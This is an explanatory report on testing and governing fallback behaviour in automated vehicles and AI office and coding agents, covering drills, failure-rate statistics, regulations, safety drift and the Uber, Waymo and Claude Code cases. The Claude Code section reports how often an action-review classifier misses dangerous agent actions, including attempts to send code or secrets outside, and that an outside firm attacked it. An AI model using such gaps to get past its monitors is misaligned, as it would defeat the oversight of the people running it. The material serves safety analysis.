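A drill can show whether an operator's staff could cope with many fallbacks at once. The operator can run one without stopping cars in traffic. It can park a few cars on a closed site, have software send requests on behalf of several hundred more, and handle them all with its real assistants, phone lines and recovery crews. Observers can then time how long the last request waits and check whether an ambulance dispatcher can get through.

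*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide, reports that Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles require companies to send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. An operator with five recovery crews, each needing 20 minutes per car, could comply when one or two cars stop. If 100 stopped at the same time, only five would have a crew on the way within 15 minutes.

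Staff who expect a drill will probably respond faster than usual, so the operator should hold some drills without notice and at night. It can also send a third of the assistants home or disconnect the main phone line, since a real emergency might leave it short of staff and without that line. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026) gives guidance on training and assessing individual assistants, but even well-trained assistants can receive more requests than they can handle.

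Monitoring a system in service can reveal faults that testers didn't think to inject and show how often each fault occurs. Manufacturers use California DMV's *Dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure reporting template* to report the date, time, coordinates and causes of failures that affect driving. Loss of communication has its own code, so a hundred reports with that code in the same minute would suggest a shared cause. Manufacturers of privately owned cars may leave out the time and place, which would hide such a cluster.

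A recorder designed for crashes may also miss a fallback that ends without a crash. Associations of vehicle makers and suppliers told UN experts that sudden deceleration and a vehicle's last stop are unreliable signs of a crash in heavy vehicles, GlobalAutoRegs reports. An operator can avoid guessing from the vehicle's movement by setting the recorder to start when the vehicle switches to fallback mode. The main drawback of monitoring is that it reveals a danger only after people have been exposed to it.

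### What to measure

All the tests should use the same measures, so that engineers can compare a simulation with a drill or a month of service.

| Measure | Automated car | Office agent |
|---|---|---|
| How often it enters fallback | Switches per 1,000 hours, with nuisance activations counted separately | Switches per 1,000 tasks, counted the same way |
| How often the fallback succeeds | Share of switches that reach the end state planned for that fault | Share that reach the planned mode |
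| Time to reach it | From the fault to the end of the manoeuvre | From the fault to the last action outside the new limits |
| Quality of the final state | Risk per minute where the car stands | Half-finished jobs, locks and wrong records |
| Time to clear | Until the car is out of the way | Until staff finish or reverse the work |
| Harm still possible | What the car could hit if it moved again | What an attacker could still make the agent do |
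| Service kept | Share of trips completed | Share of tasks completed |

Response time should be measured from when the fault occurs, not from when the fallback triggers. If a car takes 4 seconds to detect a fault and another 6 to stop, it has driven with the fault for 10 seconds, but a log that begins at the trigger will show only 6. Testers know exactly when they injected a fault, but when one occurs in service, investigators may have to work out when it began from sensor data recorded before the trigger.

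#### Why the success rate misleads

A car that stops on a railway crossing may still have reached its minimal risk condition (MRC). A test that checks only whether the car stopped would count this as a success.

Two hypothetical designs show how misleading the success rate can be. Design A always stops in its lane, while design B tries to reach the shoulder. Each stopping place has the illustrative risk given earlier for a 20-minute wait, and failing to make a controlled stop has a risk of 500.

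| Result of 1,000 fallbacks | Risk of each | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped in the lane | 41 | 998 | 85 |
| Stopped on the shoulder | 7 | 0 | 900 |
| No controlled stop | 500 | 2 | 15 |
| Success rate | | 99.8% | 98.5% |
| Total risk | | 41,918 | 17,285 |

Design B fails more than seven times as often as Design A but has less than half the total risk. Design A would be better only if each failure had a risk above about 2,400.

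A low average risk can hide a rare disaster. If one stop in 1,000 is on a railway crossing and has a risk of 5,000, it adds only 5 to the average. Testers should therefore list the worst stops separately and find out why the car chose those places. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, 2026) lists 12 criteria for deciding whether a driving system is ready for release, including separate ones for high-severity events and impeded progress. Testers should not use a good average on one criterion to excuse a bad result on another.

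False alarms can also inflate the success rate. Suppose a fallback succeeds in 8 of 10 real faults and in all 990 false alarms. Its overall success rate is 99.8%, although it fails in one in five real faults.

### What 300 successes can show

Suppose engineers inject 300 faults and the fallback succeeds every time. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

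(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A fallback that passes all 300 tests could still have a failure rate as high as about 1%, because one with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. For any large number of tests without a failure, this upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests.

A single failure in the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. If the engineers then change the software, the earlier successes were recorded on an older version. The cautious choice is to restart the count, because fixing one fault can easily change how the system responds to another.

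The bound applies only to the faults tested, in the proportions tested. The 300 successes give no bound for a fault that nobody injected. If the 300 tests cover ten kinds of fault with 30 tests each, the bound for any one kind is about 9.5%. The proportions can matter even more. Suppose 290 tests involve sensors and 10 involve the network. A fallback that fails in a quarter of network faults still has about a 6% chance of passing all 10 network tests. If half of the faults in service come from the network, that fallback will fail at least 12.5% of the time.

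Repeated tests can also be less informative than they look. Running the same deterministic simulation 300 times gives no more information than running it once. If engineers test a car 20 times at each of 15 places, and the result depends entirely on the place, they have only 15 independent tests. Even if the fallback never fails, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 18%. Varying the place, speed, traffic and moment of failure is usually better than repeating a convenient test.

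Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often the system needs its fallback and how much harm a failure does. A fleet that enters fallback 1,000 times a month would have about ten failures a month. An office agent that needs its fallback twice a year would have about one failure in 50 years. That may be acceptable for a read-only mode, but not if a failure could delete the only copy of the records.

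### What the UN rules require

UN Regulation 185 leaves much of this judgment to the manufacturer's safety case. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission's proposed guidance on "sufficient" testing of the fallback response encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and justify the total number, but the Commission removed references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. A manufacturer could therefore argue for 30 tests instead of 300. An assessor should ask for the upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 10% at 95% confidence if all 30 tests pass.

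The regulation's reporting duties include a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary. According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE pointed out in an April 2026 comment that these duties don't cover a car that reaches that condition in an unsafe place or conflicts that occur on the way there. On this reading, a manufacturer would not have to report a stop as a failed fallback even if the car stopped on a railway crossing or another driver had to swerve to avoid it.

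SAE's comment concerns one category of report, and other categories may cover some of these events. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a later proposal for the guidance would make repeated departures from the driving requirements reportable, as well as departures from the remote assistance described in the safety case. A single bad stop that causes no crash could still go unreported, unless it revealed an unreasonable risk to safety.

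Guidance is unlikely to close this gap, because it can't create new duties. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists March 2027 as its possible adoption date. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports a proposed timetable for amending the regulation, with intermediate drafts due by January 2028. Regulators could use that time to add two items to the report: where the car stopped and whether anyone had to avoid it. Manufacturers can record both without waiting for a rule.

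### What China's standard requires

The Chinese draft of June 2026 became a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

The June draft required cars to handle a lost connection by themselves, and 刘 reports that a Level 4 system also had to keep performing the whole driving task while receiving remote assistance. The final text also covers remote assistance, according to TechNode. These requirements address the weakness that the Wuhan stoppage appeared to expose. A thorough test would cut the link during normal driving, a request for help and the fallback manoeuvre, since the car may respond differently in each case.

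The standard sets a stricter goal for where a Level 4 car should stop than for where a Level 3 car should. Sun Hang, one of its drafters, told Xinhua that a Level 4 car should aim for a safe area clear of traffic, not just the roadside. Checking whether the car reached such an area is a better way to judge a fallback than checking only that it stopped, but assessors still have to decide what makes an area safe.

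Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the spring draft, found the draft largely qualitative, with undefined words such as "reasonable" and "sufficient". The draft had few numerical criteria, and most of them applied to Level 3. If the final text is similar, approving authorities will have considerable discretion over cars with no driver to correct a bad stop.

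Manufacturers do face outside checks. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes a review of a manufacturer's safety capability, an audit of its safety file, and third-party tests that combine simulation, test tracks and roads. Regulators can also review a manufacturer's safety management periodically after approval, according to Xiao and Ge (2026), in *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*. These reviews matter because a software update can change the fallback that the original tests covered.

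### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers software agents as well as machines, but its detailed safety requirements apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. The office agent would probably not be classed as high-risk. The requirements largely exclude cars too, because the EU regulates them through its vehicle approval laws.

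Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can, where appropriate and proportionate, interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". A button that only ends the program may not be enough. For an agent that updates a thousand job applications, a tester should press the button at every stage of the update and check whether any applicant has been lost or wrongly rejected.

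Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but they are free to use other methods. The article sets no success rate or number of tests, so a provider could satisfy an assessor with a written plan that nobody has tried under realistic conditions, unless the assessor asks for test results.

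Under the Act's original timetable, these requirements would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products, so providers should check the dates in the current consolidated text.

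## How pressure for usefulness weakens cautious settings

A fallback trigger that was set well and tested thoroughly can still be a poor one a year later, because people keep adjusting it. Needless fallbacks happen often, and everyone they inconvenience can complain, but no one sees the accidents that fallbacks prevent. Most requests to change a setting are therefore to loosen it.

Suppose a robotaxi company raises the threshold for triggering a stop by 20% because its cars stop needlessly 1,000 times a month. Needless stops fall immediately, and passengers notice. If the change also raises the rate of serious crashes from one in ten years to one in two, the chance of a year without one falls only from 90% to 61%. The company will therefore probably see no serious crash that year, and may take this as evidence for another increase. Five increases of 20% multiply the threshold by about 2.5,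 even though nobody proposed so large a change.

### Two accounts of drift

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured work as moving within a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of acceptable performance. Managers push work away from the first by cutting costs, and workers push it away from the second by saving effort. Together they push it towards the third, where an accident may happen.

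Backup defences can hide this weakening, because when a system has several, breaching one has no immediate effect and nobody notices. Rasmussen traced the Zeebrugge ferry disaster of 1987 to decisions about passenger numbers, cargo, schedules and docking. Different people made these decisions, each trying to work efficiently, and none could see how much of the safety margin the others had already used.

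Rasmussen drew on field studies and on court reports from accidents, including Bhopal and Chernobyl. These sources are rich, but the court reports omit companies that faced the same pressure without an accident. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a simulation, which supports the logic of the account but can't show how common the drift is in real organisations.

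The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained why the people involved may see nothing wrong. On space shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster in 1986, hot gas repeatedly eroded the O-rings that sealed the booster rockets. NASA accepted a little damage, then more, until flying with damaged seals became routine. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how the warnings lost their force. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by one with little or none. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. The rest became so frequent that engineers took them as a sign the shuttle was working as predicted. NASA stopped flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, so the drift affected problems whose danger was ambiguous. Nuisance activations create the same ambiguity, since each one seems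 to confirm that the alarm means nothing.

Vaughan's evidence was a detailed history of one organisation. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* lists 160 interviews from the official investigation, Vaughan's own interviews and 122,000 pages of NASA material. Vaughan had expected to find misconduct but concluded otherwise, which makes the conclusion more convincing. The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after years of foam strikes during launches, provided a second case. It was not a fully independent test, because Vaughan joined the investigation and wrote a chapter of its report (Vaughan 2006, *NASA Revisited*).

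*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) identifies production pressure and a lack of negative consequences among the contributing factors across high-risk industries, but calls its framework preliminary. The research is good reason to watch for drift, though it doesn't show how fast cautious settings erode or what share of loosened settings never hurt anyone.

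### Uber's one-second delay

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report by the US accident investigators, the NTSB, found that the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying them as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not predict their path.

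Uber's self-driving car recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second, because the company worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The delay gave the car time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator when it began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and it hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

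In addition to the delay, Uber set a cautious limit of 5 m/s³ on how quickly the braking force could build up. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 km/h under this limit, but to about 37 km/h under the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted after the crash. An impact at 37 km/h would have had roughly a third of the energy of the actual one.

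Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. The Los Angeles Times (2018), citing the preliminary findings, reported that emergency braking was off under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". According to NTSB's final report, Uber introduced the delay because of false alarms, but disabled Volvo's system because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

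That left the operator as the main defence. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The operator was streaming a television show and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Supervisors could have spotted the problem in camera recordings but rarely reviewed them.

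The Uber case supports what Rasmussen wrote about backup defences better than it supports gradual drift. Uber weakened several of these defences for separate reasons, and each decision made Uber rely more on the same person. The case is weak evidence of gradual drift because the investigators don't describe Uber lengthening the delay little by little.

### Waymo's confirmation checks

Three days after the San Francisco blackout, Waymo announced a change to the checks that had overloaded its remote assistants. Waymo wrote that it had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" and was now refining them "to match our current scale". Bloomberg Law's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that the planned update would tell cars about regional outages so that they could cross junctions without working traffic lights "more decisively".

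Information about a power outage is a good reason for a self-driving car to request less help at a dark traffic signal, because the outage explains why the signal is dark. A larger fleet is a weaker reason, because it lengthens the queue for assistants but doesn't make crossing without a check any safer.

Suppose one check in 100 prevents a mistake that would do 100 units of harm, so each check prevents 1 unit on average. If a car waiting in a lane adds 2 units of expected harm a minute, the check is worthwhile only if the answer arrives within half a minute. A ten-second wait adds about 0.3 units, but a 20-minute wait adds 40. The same check can therefore be worthwhile on an ordinary day but harmful in a blackout, which is a reason to skip it when the queue is long rather than remove it permanently.

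Waymo's statement gives the number of dark signals its cars crossed, but not how often an assistant prevented a mistake. Without that second figure, outsiders can't tell whether the company has corrected an excessive precaution or given up a useful one.

### Approval prompts for coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user to approve every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default "purposefully conservative". Users relied on it less as they gained experience. According to a summary of Anthropic's autonomy study on jc-aiwiki, new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

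Anthropic cautions that part of this increase may come from people adjusting the product to suit a preference they already had. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they stepped in when something seemed unusual. Some had probably switched from step-by-step approval to a different kind of supervision.

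Users who kept the prompts seldom refused one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of them, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Since most commands are harmless, these rates alone don't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

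The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But many real users had already switched off much of the protection. By June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had a standing rule allowing any shell command or something nearly equivalent, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic's replacement, auto mode, uses a classifier to review risky actions before they run. It became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. In the experiment it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

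The classifier has been through the same trade-off between caution and usefulness. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. Anthropic published these early results:

| Classifier | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose an agent attempts 10 dangerous actions for every 10,000 harmless ones. The second stage then avoids 810 false alarms and lets through about one more dangerous action. This is worthwhile if a missed action is less than about 780 times as harmful as a false alarm. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, so the second stage may be worthwhile when the danger is a mistake in a test file, but not when it is the deletion of a live database. The figure for missed actions is uncertain because it comes from only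 52 real cases.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and flagged sessions are not typical, so differences in the users or their work may explain part of the gap.

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to manual approval, which relies on the reviewers who did worse in the experiment. A person may pay more attention to a prompt that follows several blocks, but the experiment didn't test that.

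### When loosening is right

A strict setting can prevent less harm than a milder one if many users switch it off. Suppose a strict mode prevents 90% of harm while it is on, but 40% of users disable it. It then prevents 54% of harm overall. A milder mode that prevents 75% while on, and that only 5% of users disable, prevents about 71%. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

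Rasmussen similarly argued that excessive safety margins tend to deteriorate unpredictably under pressure, so working close to a limit that everyone can see may be safer than demanding a wide margin. People may also use up any extra margin by working faster.

This argument is dangerous because it can justify almost any change. If people ignore a safeguard, a weaker one looks like an improvement on current practice. If they then ignore the weaker one, an even weaker one looks like an improvement too. Anthropic recognises that the baseline matters, calling auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had bypassed all checks but "arguably a regression" for those who had reviewed every action carefully. Designers should compare a new setting both with what people do now and with the original setting when used properly.

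### Telling correction from erosion

Four tests help to separate a justified change from a gradual surrender.

**Did someone specify the evidence beforehand?** Suppose staff approve 98% of the office agent's refund requests, and a manager wants the agent to pay refunds under £20 by itself. The approval rate is poor evidence because it includes careless approvals. The manager could instead decide in advance to have a second person examine 3,000 small requests, and to go ahead only if none is wrong. Finding no errors would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. A period without reported problems is not enough evidence to go ahead. Vaughan notes that the Columbia investigators criticised NASA for "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices".

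A decision to loosen a fallback should compare the harm the fallback causes with the harm that would occur without it. Suppose requiring approval delays 1,000 small refunds a week, and each delay does 0.01 units of harm, for a total of 10 units. At an error rate of 0.1%, automatic payment would produce one wrong refund a week. If that refund does 1 unit of harm, switching to automatic payment is worthwhile. For deletions, the same calculation could easily favor keeping the approval requirement.

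**Does someone who isn't judged on availability approve the change?** After Challenger, investigators called for an independent safety office at NASA, but Vaughan writes that the local safety offices were still funded by the activities they oversaw. After Columbia, investigators recommended a technical authority with separate funding and no responsibility for schedule or cost. At Uber, the head of operations was also the safety manager until the company created a separate safety department after the crash. These cases make independence look sensible, though they don't show how many accidents it prevents. A reviewer who answers only for accidents is biased towards refusing every change, so the reviewer should also answer for harm from needless fallbacks.

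The manager could make the new refund rule easier to reverse by setting it to expire after three months and restoring approvals at once if small refunds exceed twice their usual weekly total. That limit would also catch customers who discover that nobody checks claims under £20.

The public evidence on the three cases is uneven:

| Test | Uber's delay | Waymo's checks | Claude Code's auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
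| Evidence specified beforehand | NTSB found risk assessment inadequate | No criteria in Waymo's statement | Results published, but no pass mark |
| Both harms counted | No hard braking just to soften a crash | Delays described, but not mistakes prevented | Misses and false alarms both measured |
| Independent approval | No safety division | Not stated | Outside testers, but Anthropic decided |
| Way back | Uber removed the delay after the crash | Not stated | Users can return to manual approval |

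### Remedies

A more accurate trigger can remove the reason to loosen a cautious setting. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to remember an object's earlier positions even when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency and set priorities for conflicting brake commands, so Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It shortened the one-second delay in stages, testing the effect, and then removed it. NTSB records that Uber saw no increase in false alarms, but Uber had also cut its top testing speed from 72 to 40 km/h, so the result is less informative about faster roads.

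More context can improve a software trigger as well. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, attacked auto mode's classifier. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic doesn't report how the change affected false alarms.

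Asking people fewer, more meaningful questions should also help. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan lets users judge the purpose of the work, though they may reject one because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. Fewer prompts alone won't be enough, since even early in a session the testers caught only about one dangerous command in six.

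Some limits should therefore not depend on the user. Auto mode sets aside the broadest standing permissions, such as permission to run any Python program. Its designers also intend the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets outside, but an early version missed 5.7% of simulated attempts, according to Anthropic. A user can also leave auto mode or run the command by hand, so the designer has to enforce a binding limit in the tool server or the credential. A fixed limit will sometimes be wrong, and people with no legitimate way past it may borrow an administrator's login. It is safer to offer an emergency exception that needs a second person's approval, covers one action and expires within an hour.

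Organisations also need a record of every change, and somebody with the time to read it and the authority to act on it. The Challenger investigators found that flights had continued despite O-ring erosion, with no record of the waivers that allowed them. Vaughan reports that NASA then began recording all anomalies and analysing trends, but that staff cuts weakened this work before the Columbia accident.

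Each entry should include the old and new values, the reason, the approver, the expiry date and the total change since the last full test. In the robotaxi example, each of the five 20% increases might look harmless on its own, but the running total would show a 149% increase. The company could require a full retest whenever the total passes 30%, which would stop the second increase until the tests were complete.
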